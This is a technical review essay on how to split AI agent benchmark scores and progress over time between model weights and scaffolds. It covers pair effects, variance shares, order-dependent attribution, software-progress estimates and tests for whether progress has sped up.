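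Strict additivity therefore fails on both leaderboards, but this doesn't prove that particular models suit particular scaffolds, because the pair term also includes chance and unrecorded changes. When Bulut predicted runs whose exact pair was already in the data, the 95% intervals contained the true ability only 58% of the time. Resubmitting a system under the same labels can thus produce a "pair effect" even if the model and scaffold don't suit each other especially well.

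Corrupted data can also produce an extreme pair effect. The results file for a Gemini 3 Pro run in *mini-swe-agent* marked every task as failed, although the run's summary reported 69.6%. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet run reported 52.8%, but the results in its file came to about 10%. Bulut dropped both runs. Leaving them in raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67, because neither the models nor the scaffolds did badly elsewhere and the regression could only fit the failures as extreme pair effects. Only 41 of the original 168 runs reported a score that Bulut could check, so other damaged files may remain.

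### Predicting runs nobody has made

Predicting the scores of held-out runs is a more practical test of the split. Bulut did this from the model and scaffold alone. For 36 SWE-bench Verified runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together, the predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the error was 4.1 points for the 102 runs whose model and scaffold both appeared in other runs. When only one of the two had appeared, the error was about 11 points on both benchmarks.

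The scaffold estimates contributed little to these predictions. Using the average score of the same model's other runs as the prediction gave an error of 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, slightly better than the regression, and 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly worse.

A common shortcut is to add the model's average score to the scaffold's and subtract the overall average. This did much worse, with errors of 13.7 and 12.1 points. It can count the same advantage twice. Suppose the overall average is 50%, and an ordinary scaffold averages 70% because only strong models have used it. The shortcut then predicts 90% for a model that also averages 70%.

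Bulut's simulations suggest that the pair variance limits how accurate predictions for untried pairs can be. The prediction error was about 5 points when the pair standard deviation was 0.3 logits, and 14 to 15 points when it was 1.0. The standard deviations estimated from real data, 0.31 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.54 on SWE-bench Verified, are closer to the lower value.

Model effects stay largely consistent when the scaffold changes, but the .95 correlation with Terminus 2 scores mentioned earlier, based on 25 models, still leaves about a tenth of the variance unexplained. For models as varied as those on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the typical error is about half a logit. That is small enough to locate a model on a trend spanning several years, but too large to rank models of similar ability.

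### The additive shortcut

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, leave out the pair term altogether:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j$$

With the additive form, leaderboards can be joined even if they share few or no combinations of model and scaffold, because they often have individual models or scaffolds in common that serve as links. Ge and colleagues use it to combine SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark on making software faster.

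One paper reports that an agent's ability is the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect, with no interaction between them. Its main evidence is the method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the method scored .930 for combinations it had not seen, compared with .852 for predicting each task's average solve rate and .949 for a version trained on all the data.

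AUC is a weak test of additivity. When Ge and colleagues compared formulas on SWE-bench Verified, adding model and scaffold ability gave an AUC of .939, and using only the larger of the two gave .937. AUC barely distinguishes these formulas, even though they represent very different ways for a model and a scaffold to combine. Much of the AUC comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Bulut found that, within a single run, his regression ordered tasks no better than their overall solve rates did.

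Bulut disagrees with Ge and colleagues less than it seems. Both find that adding the model and scaffold effects predicts results well, and Bulut's more sensitive test also detects departures from additivity. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may stop holding as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

The ranking of scaffolds is less reliable than the ranking of models, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. Scaffolds that appear once, with a capable model, tend to rank high. Claude Code ranks 65th because Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

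### The case for large scaffold effects

*Coding Agents Have Converged* uses the same SWE-bench Verified results as Bulut but emphasises how much one model's score can vary between scaffolds. Across nine scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range among all models run in at least two scaffolds was 15.6 points. When different models ran in the same scaffold, the median range was 12.0 points.

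*Coding Agents Have Converged* also fits an additive formula to 20 combinations of model and scaffold. The scaffold effects span 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9, so the two look similar in size. The formula explains 98.9% of the variation, but it would explain about 79% even of pure noise, because with 10 scaffolds and 7 models it estimates 16 numbers from only 20 averages.

The stronger evidence concerns interactions. Take two scaffolds and two models, and measure the first scaffold's lead over the second with each model. The interaction is the difference between the two leads:

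$$\big[y(s_1, m_1) - y(s_2, m_1)\big] - \big[y(s_1, m_2) - y(s_2, m_2)\big]$$

Six of nine such interactions are significant after correcting for the number of tests. The scaffold epam-ai-run beats SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet, an interaction of 44. Some of this could come from using raw scores, because the same gain in logits adds fewer points to a system that already solves most tasks. But that can't explain why the order of scaffolds reverses between models, as it does in Bulut's version of the data. There, epam-ai-run gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best average result, 53%, but solves only 26% with GPT-4o, which reaches 38% to 39% with Agentless and AutoCodeRover.

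However, all three comparisons rely on epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pair whose three submissions solved between 198 and 314 tasks. The analysis uses their average of 263. The table shows the results with the weakest submission instead.

| Scaffold compared with epam-ai-run | Second model | Interaction with the average (tasks) | With the weakest submission |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | +44 | −21 |
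| Agentless | GPT-4o | −75.5 | −10.5 |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4o | −83 | −18 |

The signs depend only on which scaffold comes first in the formula. The first interaction changes direction and the other two nearly disappear. With the strongest submission, all three would grow. The significance tests resample tasks but not submissions, so they don't account for the uncertainty from the choice of submission.

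The ranking of models seems more stable than the ranking of scaffolds. Bulut compared pairs of models that had both run in the same two scaffolds. The better model differed between the scaffolds in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps.

### A grid in which scaffolds dominate

The position paper by Zhang and colleagues argues that scaffolds often matter as much as models or more. The claim covers long tasks and frontier models of similar ability, and its main experimental support is the grid of SWE-bench Verified runs whose cost appeared earlier. These are the average scores from two runs on 100 tasks:

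| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance across scaffolds for each model, which averages 18.48, and the variance across models in each scaffold, which averages 2.37. The ratio is 7.8. But Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that pair effects contribute to both averages in any table with every cell filled. Separating out the pair effects attributes 87.5% of the variance to scaffolds, 3% to models and 9.5% to pairs.

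The choice of models and scaffolds made a result like this likely. The researchers picked three models whose scores on a public coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of each other, and built scaffolds that differed as much as possible in error handling and checking. The minimal scaffold never retries a failed tool call and keeps the whole history, while the full one checks its own work and can return to an earlier state. The grid is good evidence that fixing a poor scaffold can help more than switching to a similar model, but it provides little evidence about models that differ more.

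The grid's rankings also reverse in six of nine comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of interactions. The models' overall averages are within 2 points of each other, so small differences on 100 tasks can reverse their order.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller comparison of three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, using 15 tasks for each combination. Changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by up to 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. Scaffolds accounted for 2.9% of the variance in outcomes, models for 0.8%, and tasks for most of the rest.

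With only 15 tasks, though, a difference of 26.7 points is four tasks. If neither factor had any effect, chance could still give average shares of up to about 1.7% for scaffolds and 1.1% for models. The researchers report that the differences are not significant and treat the shares only as an ordering, which the data hardly support.

Their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, shows more clearly that a scaffold can hide differences between models. Agents have to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer itself, and seven models using it produced identical submissions. A script with no language model scored 96.8 on the public leaderboard, against 97.5 for the best agents. When the researchers gave those jobs to the models and checked the submitted records for accuracy, average scores for eight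 models ranged from 0 to 0.974. The share of variation in scores that is due to models therefore depends partly on how much work the scaffold leaves to them.

### Experiments that vary both factors

In observational data, teams choose models and scaffolds together, and a well-funded team may use both a better model and a better scaffold. Designed experiments avoid this confounding by running every model in every scaffold.

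*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contrast between scaffold and model effects in the other direction. The researchers used the Corral evaluation software to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds across eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown chemicals. They first gave the models separate tests of knowledge and reasoning in each domain, then used the results to predict success on the agent tasks.

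Reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. Including knowledge brings the models' share to 45.2% (90% interval 41.4% to 48.8%). Most of the rest comes from differences between domains and tasks. Bulut's shares exclude those differences, and if we exclude them here too, models account for more than 95% of the remaining explained variance.

But the two scaffolds were very similar. One had the model write its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and the other used the structured tool calls built into the model's interface. Both ran the same loop with the same tools. The models included one from August 2024 and one from September 2025. The experiment was therefore nearly the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' grid, since it tested very different models in nearly equivalent scaffolds. Its best-fitting formula also has no term for model-scaffold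 pairs, so the scaffold's 1.5% excludes any effect of a scaffold suiting a particular model.

*MedicalHarness* has a more even design, with each of five open-weight models run in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times, 8,025 runs in total, which let them separate the effects of particular model-scaffold pairs from variation between repeated runs. Scaffolds and these pair effects together account for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes. No scaffold was best for every model and kind of task.

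### How the choice of systems changes the shares

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, filled every cell of a table with ten models and seven scaffolds, using 274 office and software tasks. Because they published every average, we can recalculate the shares after removing some of the rows and columns:

| Systems included | Model | Scaffold | Pair and chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All ten models and seven scaffolds | 51% | 11% | 38% |
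| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Also without the Nanobot scaffold | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Qwen3.8-27B scores 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose, so this one model produces most of the pair variance in the first row. Gemma-4-31B is much weaker than the other eight models left after Qwen is removed. Removing Gemma too cuts the model variance from 12.1 to 1.9 squared points, while the scaffold variance only falls from 1.9 to 1.7. Nanobot is the weakest scaffold for most models, and removing it reduces the scaffold variance to 0.2.

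The eight similar models are also a fair test of Zhang and colleagues' thesis. They say an experiment could refute it by finding more variance across models than across scaffolds. With all seven scaffolds, the average variance is nearly equal, at 4.5 across models and 4.3 across scaffolds, whereas the ratio in their grid is 7.8 to 1.

The last column partly reflects chance because each combination ran only once on each task. To check how much of it is useful, Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then compared those choices with a single shared scaffold on other tasks. Average scores changed by no more than 0.14 points, but the share of tasks with full credit rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Matching scaffolds to models therefore helps with finishing every part of a task, even when it barely affects the average score.

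Scaffold effects can also look much larger when reported as a range than as a share of variance. If scaffolds vary with a standard deviation of 8 points and models with one of 20, scaffolds account for 14% of the combined variance, but one model tried in nine scaffolds would have an expected range of about 24 points. Squaring makes the smaller factor look smaller, while the expected range grows with the number of scaffolds tried and is 2.6 times as wide for nine scaffolds as for two. The 29.8-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore quite compatible with a scaffold share of 14%.

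The maturity of the scaffolds probably matters too. SWE-bench Verified has submissions going back to October 2023, when teams were still working out how to build agents. One early system retrieved relevant files and asked for a patch, with no agent loop, and Ge and colleagues estimate that this scaffold is 1.8 logits below the next worst. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs began in October 2025, when working designs were well known, and their scaffold variance is about a quarter of that in the SWE-bench core. The three established scaffolds that Vats and Golev compared also gave each model similar pass rates. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 also differ in their tasks and models, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in variance comes from scaffolds maturing.

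### What a sparse leaderboard supports

An analyst with a sparse leaderboard can usually estimate large differences between models, most reliably for models that share several scaffolds with others. Before fitting anything, it is worth checking the task results against the reported scores and finding the connected core. If the shares in the core differ greatly from those in the full table, as they do on SWE-bench Verified, the analyst can't tell from the full table how much scaffolds matter.

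It helps to publish the variances in logits beside the shares, and to list the models and scaffolds included. Otherwise a reader could take "scaffolds account for 8%" as a fact about agents in general. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 8% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.47 logits, or about 12 percentage points for a task with a 50% chance of success, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

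Scaffolds that have run with only one model should not appear in a ranking of scaffolds. If a company reports a record score using an undisclosed model in a new in-house scaffold, we can conclude that the system is good, but we can't tell from the score alone whether to credit the model or the scaffold. Predictions for untried combinations need wide intervals. With a pair standard deviation of 0.54 logits, a 95% interval extends at least 1.06 logits either way, even if the model and scaffold effects are known exactly.

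An analyst also cannot fill the gaps by assuming that each developer's own scaffold suits its models best. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared six scaffolds on three benchmarks and found that Claude models did best in Claude Code on two of the benchmarks but did better in OpenHands on a set of Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT models never got their highest score in Codex. Pair effects may not carry over between benchmarks either. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Kimi in Codex scored below its expected result on a set of SWE-bench tasks and above it on LOCA-Bench.

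The share of score variance due to scaffolds does not measure their share of progress. If every team made the same improvement to its scaffold in the same month, scaffolds could raise all the later scores while differing very little from one another. The scaffold variance would be close to zero, and part of the rise would look like an improvement in the models. Dividing a gain over time between models and scaffolds requires comparing old and new versions of both.

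## Dividing a gain over time between weights and tooling

To divide a gain, an evaluator needs at least four scores: an old and a new model, each run in an old and a new scaffold. Models B and C and scaffolds P and R from the constructed table make a convenient example:

| | Old scaffold (P) | New scaffold (R) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model (B) | 40 | 50 |
| New model (C) | 55 | 80 |

The system improves by 40 points, from B in P to C in R. New weights alone add 15 points and the new scaffold alone adds 10. The other 15 points appear only when both change:

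$$80 - 55 - 50 + 40 = 15$$

Splitting the 40 points into just two numbers means assigning this combined part to either the weights or the tooling. An analyst who swaps one component at a time automatically assigns all of it to the component swapped second.

| Order of changes | Weights | Scaffold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weights first | 15 | 25 |
| Scaffold first | 30 | 10 |
| Average of both orders | 22.5 | 17.5 |

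One writer could therefore credit the weights with 38% of the gain and another with 75%, using the same four runs. The average of the two is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing what several players earn together. It treats both components alike, but splitting the combined part equally between them is only a convention and has no basis in the scores. Adding a third factor, such as the token budget, requires eight runs and allows six possible orders for changing the factors.

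The division also depends on which scaffold is the starting point. Model B came out at the same time as scaffold Q, in which it scores 52 and C scores 70. If Q is the old scaffold, the gain is 28 points, made up of 18 from the weights, −2 from the scaffold and 12 from the combination. Averaging both orders then gives the weights 24 points and the scaffold 4.

The split also depends on the scale. In logits, the gain from B in P to C in R is 1.79, with 0.61 from the weights, 0.41 from the scaffold and 0.78 from the combination of the two. The combined part's share of the gain rises from 38% to 44%. In other cases, changing the scale can remove the combined part. Suppose the score is 50% with neither change, 73% with either change alone and 88% with both. In logits these scores are 0, 1 and 2, so the two effects add up to the total gain. In percentage points, each change alone adds 23 and both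 together add 38, so the combined part is −8.

Noise affects the combined part more than any other figure in the table, because its calculation includes the errors of all four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error is 6 points for the combined part, 4.2 for either component's separate effect, and 3 for each of the averages.

The combined part can be large. In the original CORE-Bench Hard results, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 45 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent. Of those points, 9 come from the model, 14 from the scaffold and 22 from the combination.

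### Experiments that change both

Hebbar and colleagues' SIA system improves an agent's scaffold and weights in one loop. It starts with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a scaffold written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each round, a second Claude agent reads the scores and full logs, then either rewrites the scaffold or trains the weights by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. On all three reported tasks, the agent rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled, then switched to the weights.

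| Task (higher scores are better) | Start | New scaffold | New scaffold and weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifying Chinese criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a program for graphics chips | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Correcting gene-activity data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Counted in this order, the scaffold accounts for 64% of the gain on the first task, 1% on the second and 80% on the third. The second task's score is inversely proportional to running time, so a ratio is a more natural measure of its gain. The scaffold multiplied the program's speed by 1.14 and the weights multiplied it by a further 12.3, so the scaffold's share is 5% on a logarithmic scale.

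The comparison lacks a test of the trained weights in the original scaffold. Without it, any gain that depends on combining the new weights with the new scaffold is credited entirely to the weights, and the results can't show how much training would have achieved on its own. They do show that training helped after scaffold changes had stopped helping.

SIA also shows that gains from the weights and gains from the scaffold can be hard to separate. On the gene-activity task, the first trained version of the model added two lines of code that round the results to non-negative whole numbers. Hebbar and colleagues count this as knowledge in the weights that no scaffold edit had supplied. But an engineer could copy those two lines into the scaffold, and the improvement would then count as scaffold progress.

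Qi, He and colleagues (2026), in *VACE*, also tested training the weights alone. Their agents, based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, answered questions about documents (OfficeQA) and did office work with software tools (AutomationBench):

| Benchmark | Start | Scaffold only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OfficeQA | 32.1 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 45.3 |
| AutomationBench | 50.3 | 61.6 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

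Each column comes from a separate optimisation run, so these are not true four-cell tables. The weights in the last column differ from those in the "weights only" column, and the scaffolds differ too. The four-cell formula gives 3.3 points for OfficeQA and −2.3 for AutomationBench, but neither figure is the combined part for any particular pair of models and scaffolds. The table compares ways of improving an agent. Qi and colleagues suggest running every saved model with every saved scaffold as a further test.

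Separate runs can still show why the two components depend on each other. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternated between training small Qwen models and having Claude Opus 4.7 search for better scaffolds. On competition mathematics, scaffold search alone reached 0.42%, training alone 15.42%, and alternation 24.79%. The untrained model usually ran out of tokens before it gave an answer, and no scaffold change could fix that. After a little training, the first scaffold search raised the share of responses with a readable final answer by 3.5 points, compared with 0.6 points for search alone, which used ten times as many runs.

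On search questions, by contrast, either method could teach the agent to use the required answer format. Compliance peaked at 97% with training and almost 100% with scaffold search. Whichever method was applied first would get nearly all the credit for this skill, because it would leave the other almost nothing to add.

The order of development also changed the final result. Doing all the training first and all the scaffold search afterwards reached only 15.63% in mathematics. Kim and colleagues attribute this to each component adapting too closely to a version of the other that later changed. (They report each method's best score on the test set, so all of these figures are probably somewhat too high.)

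The best direct evidence comes from Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, who ran saved models in saved scaffolds. Their system trains one model to write a scaffold program and another to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. In an earlier attempt they had trained the two in alternating phases, and success eventually collapsed. To find out why, they ran two versions of the task model with and without the same saved program:

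| | Basic scaffold | With the saved program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier weights | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later weights | 48.0% | 31.0% |

Success falls by 51.5 points between the top left and bottom right cells. Of that drop, 34.5 points come from the weights, 4.0 from the program and 13.0 from the combination. One cause of the combined part, visible in the logs, is that the program looked up the last action under the wrong name, so it sometimes missed that an object was already clean and told the model to go back and clean it. In one such task, the earlier model finished with or without the program, while the later model finished in 14 turns without it but hit the 50-turn limit with it.

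During that run, the later weights actually had a newer program and scored 48.5%, 30 points below the earlier weights with the older program. Counting the weights first gives a loss of 47.5 points from the weights and a gain of 17.5 points from the new program. Counting the program first would require a run of the earlier weights with the newer program.

Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for the successful version of their system. Moving from an earlier model with the initial program to a later model with a later program raised success from 91.5% to 96.5%. One percentage point of the gain came from the weights, 3.5 from the program and 0.5 from combining the two, though differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

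### What the arithmetic can't settle

A complete table still doesn't show why a component helps, and the reason can affect who or what deserves the credit.

A gain is hardest to divide when the model was trained in a particular scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tested fine-tuned coding models on SWE-bench Verified and found that every one did worse in at least one scaffold outside its training. One scored 49.7% in OpenHands and 20.4% in *mini-swe-agent*. The original models varied less between scaffolds, so fine-tuning had created much of the difference. If *mini-swe-agent* were the old scaffold and OpenHands the new one, counting the weights first would credit all 29 points to the scaffold, even though the advantage comes partly from fine-tuning the weights.

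This dependence varies with how a model is trained. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained on examples produced valid submissions only 17.7% of the time in an unfamiliar scaffold, while one trained by reinforcement learning did so 83.9% of the time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model is robust across several scaffolds and links this to the variety of tools and formats in its training data. But variety isn't always enough. In *DCAS*, a model trained on several formats scored 50.8% in Claude Code and only 15.6% in *mini-swe-agent*.

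Weights can also take over a function that the scaffold used to perform. Suppose an old model scores 40% in a simple scaffold and 50% in one that makes it write a plan first. A new model has learned to plan by itself and scores 55% in both, so its developer drops the planning step. The system improves from 50% to 55%. Counting the change in weights first attributes 5 points to the weights and none to the scaffold. Counting the change in scaffold first attributes −10 points to the scaffold and 15 to the weights. Both accounts are correct, but the first doesn't show that the new weights replace a planning step that added 10 points to the old model's score.

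Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models to do it. Cooperation between agents may also move from tooling into the weights. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a 2025 forecast by Ho and Denain that models trained to work together would replace setups in which prompts coordinate several agents.

Some scaffolds help only newer models. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a "scaffolding ceiling", where a small model already has the right tools and context but can't use them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites an experiment in which models designed their own improvement process. This process beat other methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. In such cases, the scaffold's separate effect may be zero or negative when measured with the old model. It would be wrong to conclude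 from this that the scaffold contributed nothing, or that better weights would have produced the whole gain without it.

*Co-Harness* (2026), another system that alternates between scaffold and weight updates, notes that new weights can change which scaffold edits are meaningful. Running the new scaffold with the old model therefore measures how much that scaffold helps the old model, not how much a scaffold designed for the old model could have helped.

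Finally, the old model, B, may no longer be available to run in R. The remaining scores of 40, 55 and 80 then give only the weights-first split. Suppose the missing score lies between 40, where the new scaffold doesn't help B, and 65, where it helps B as much as it helps C. Averaging the two orders then attributes between 15 and 27.5 of the 40 points to the weights. A report could give that range as an estimate, but filling the cell with 65 and calling the split measured would assume that the combined part is zero.

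### The same problem in training compute

Researchers who study training compute also try to divide progress, in their case between larger training runs and better software. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed improvements such as tools, prompts and scaffolds as a compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

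1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that would reach the second result without the improvement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to at least 20 times the training compute. Asking a model to think step by step was worth more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks. An agent scaffold called LATS was worth more than 10 times on a coding test, but running the model with it cost about 80 times as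 much. Most of the improvements they studied were worth more than 5 times the training compute. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and they did not have high confidence in any single figure.

A compute-equivalent gain uses only one row of the four-cell table, so it can depend heavily on the model. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points in scaffold P. Switching from P to scaffold R adds 10 points to model B's score, a compute-equivalent gain of 4.6, but 25 points to model C's, a gain of 46. Davidson and colleagues noted that some improvements help larger models more, but did not try to measure this.

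Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. It estimated a roughly tenfold gain on several science and mathematics benchmarks, with wide uncertainty. A comparison of Claude versions suggested that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. An analyst who treats the reasoning-effort setting as part of the model will credit both contributions to the model. Isolating the effect of the weights would require adding effort as a third factor, which makes an eight-cell table.

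Software progress more broadly is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *C* is a model's capability on their index, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of its software. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, so that compute varied while the software stayed the same. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of

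$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

a year. Depending on the family used to estimate *k*, the plausible range runs from 1 to 50.

Like a reference scaffold, the Llama families provide a fixed point of comparison. Without one, the contributions of compute and software are hard to separate because the two have grown together, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out.

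Other recent estimates differ widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year. The figure in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from one way of averaging the data, but its overall estimate is twentyfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) works from the falling price of running benchmarks, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from small models trained with old and new methods.

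| Estimate | Software progress a year | Treatment of scaffolds |
|---|---:|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1× to 50×) | No separate term, but better scaffolds may have raised some scores |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | Covers training methods and data, not scaffolds as such |
| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | Mostly reflects the main phase of training |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Would include any scaffold change that made the runs cheaper |
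| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× at the scale of large 2023 models | None, since it measures text prediction |

None of these estimates isolates the effect of scaffolds. Multiplying one of them by a compute-equivalent gain for a new scaffold could count the same improvement twice, because the scaffold may already have raised the benchmark scores behind the estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also includes an older estimate, from 2024, in which the required compute halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year. That estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

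Software's share of progress also depends on what counts as software. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli compares a 35% figure from Epoch AI's website with an informal estimate of about 50% from Ho. As Eli understands it, Ho's estimate is higher mainly because it includes improvements made after training.

Even with a clear definition, how a gain is divided depends on which change is counted first. According to Epoch AI's account of the small-model experiments, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with a modern Transformer saved a factor of 6.3 in compute at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Moving from an LSTM at the smaller scale to a Transformer at the larger one is therefore equivalent to a 780-fold increase in LSTM compute. Counting the larger training run first attributes a factor of 30 to compute and 26 to software. Counting the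 new design first attributes a factor of 6.3 to software and about 124 to compute. On a logarithmic scale, software's share is 49% in the first case and 28% in the second.

### How to report a divided gain

A report that divides a gain between weights and scaffold should publish the scores for both models in both scaffolds, the split when the weights change first and when the scaffold changes first, and the part of the gain due to their interaction. It should give the standard errors and name the scale. It can include the average of the two splits, but only alongside them. It should also say whether the developer trained either model in either scaffold, and whether the reasoning effort and token budget stayed the same.

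For the constructed example, a short version could read: "The score rose from 40% to 80%. New weights alone added 15 points, the new scaffold alone added 10, and the remaining 15 required both. The new weights contribute 15 points if counted before the scaffold and 30 if counted after it."

With three cells, the report can divide the gain in one order, state which score is missing and explain that the second component's figure includes the whole combined part. With scores for only the old system and the new one, it should say that the gain can't be divided. Calling such a gain "model progress" matters for safety assessments. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so a developer could rewrite a scaffold between assessments without triggering another one.

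## Checking whether an apparent change of pace is real

A claim that progress has sped up depends on comparing two slopes, so anything that distorts the later part of a trend more than the earlier part can produce a false speedup. The choice of models is worth checking first, because that requires no new runs, and the scaffold last, because checking it usually requires some.

Epoch AI analysed data from 1 September 2026 and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had raised the record on its index by 14 points a year since September 2024. The record among non-reasoning models had risen by only 6 points a year.

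### How the two series were chosen

Epoch counts every model released up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it names, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It counts every later model as reasoning. Each line uses only the models that beat all earlier ones in their own series, which leaves 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models. The series overlap for about five months, so GPT-4.5 sets a non-reasoning record at 137.6 even though o1 had already reached 142.7.

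The fitted lines differ in level as well as slope. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the older pace. If a single curve were fitted to all the records, part of the jump would appear as a steeper slope.

The slower slope also depends heavily on one model. GPT-4 is the first point in the non-reasoning series, and it led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. Refitting the published scores without it raises the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and shrinks the speed-up from a factor of 2.2 to 1.3. Leaving GPT-4 out is no more correct than keeping it, since the year without a new leader did happen. But because the apparent doubling depends on one early point, it is weaker evidence of a real change of pace than one would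 expect from 23 models.

More early data would help, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the index back to December 2021. It reports growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

### Looking for a break without choosing the date

Epoch's split relies on knowing which models reason. Ho and colleagues let the data choose the date instead. They fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

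$$C(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

The slope is *b* before the break and *b* + *c* after it. They count an acceleration as detected if the second slope is more than twice the first.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated benchmark scores for models whose true progress they knew. With moderate noise, it caught a real doubling of pace within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If we start with a 20% chance that an acceleration is real, and the method always detects real ones, a detection raises that chance to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that need other evidence.

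On the historical data, they found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just short of their own threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the index's break to April 2024, but dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. OpenAI released its first reasoning models between those dates, in September. A break in April can't be due to them, so either something else changed first or the estimated date is a few months off.

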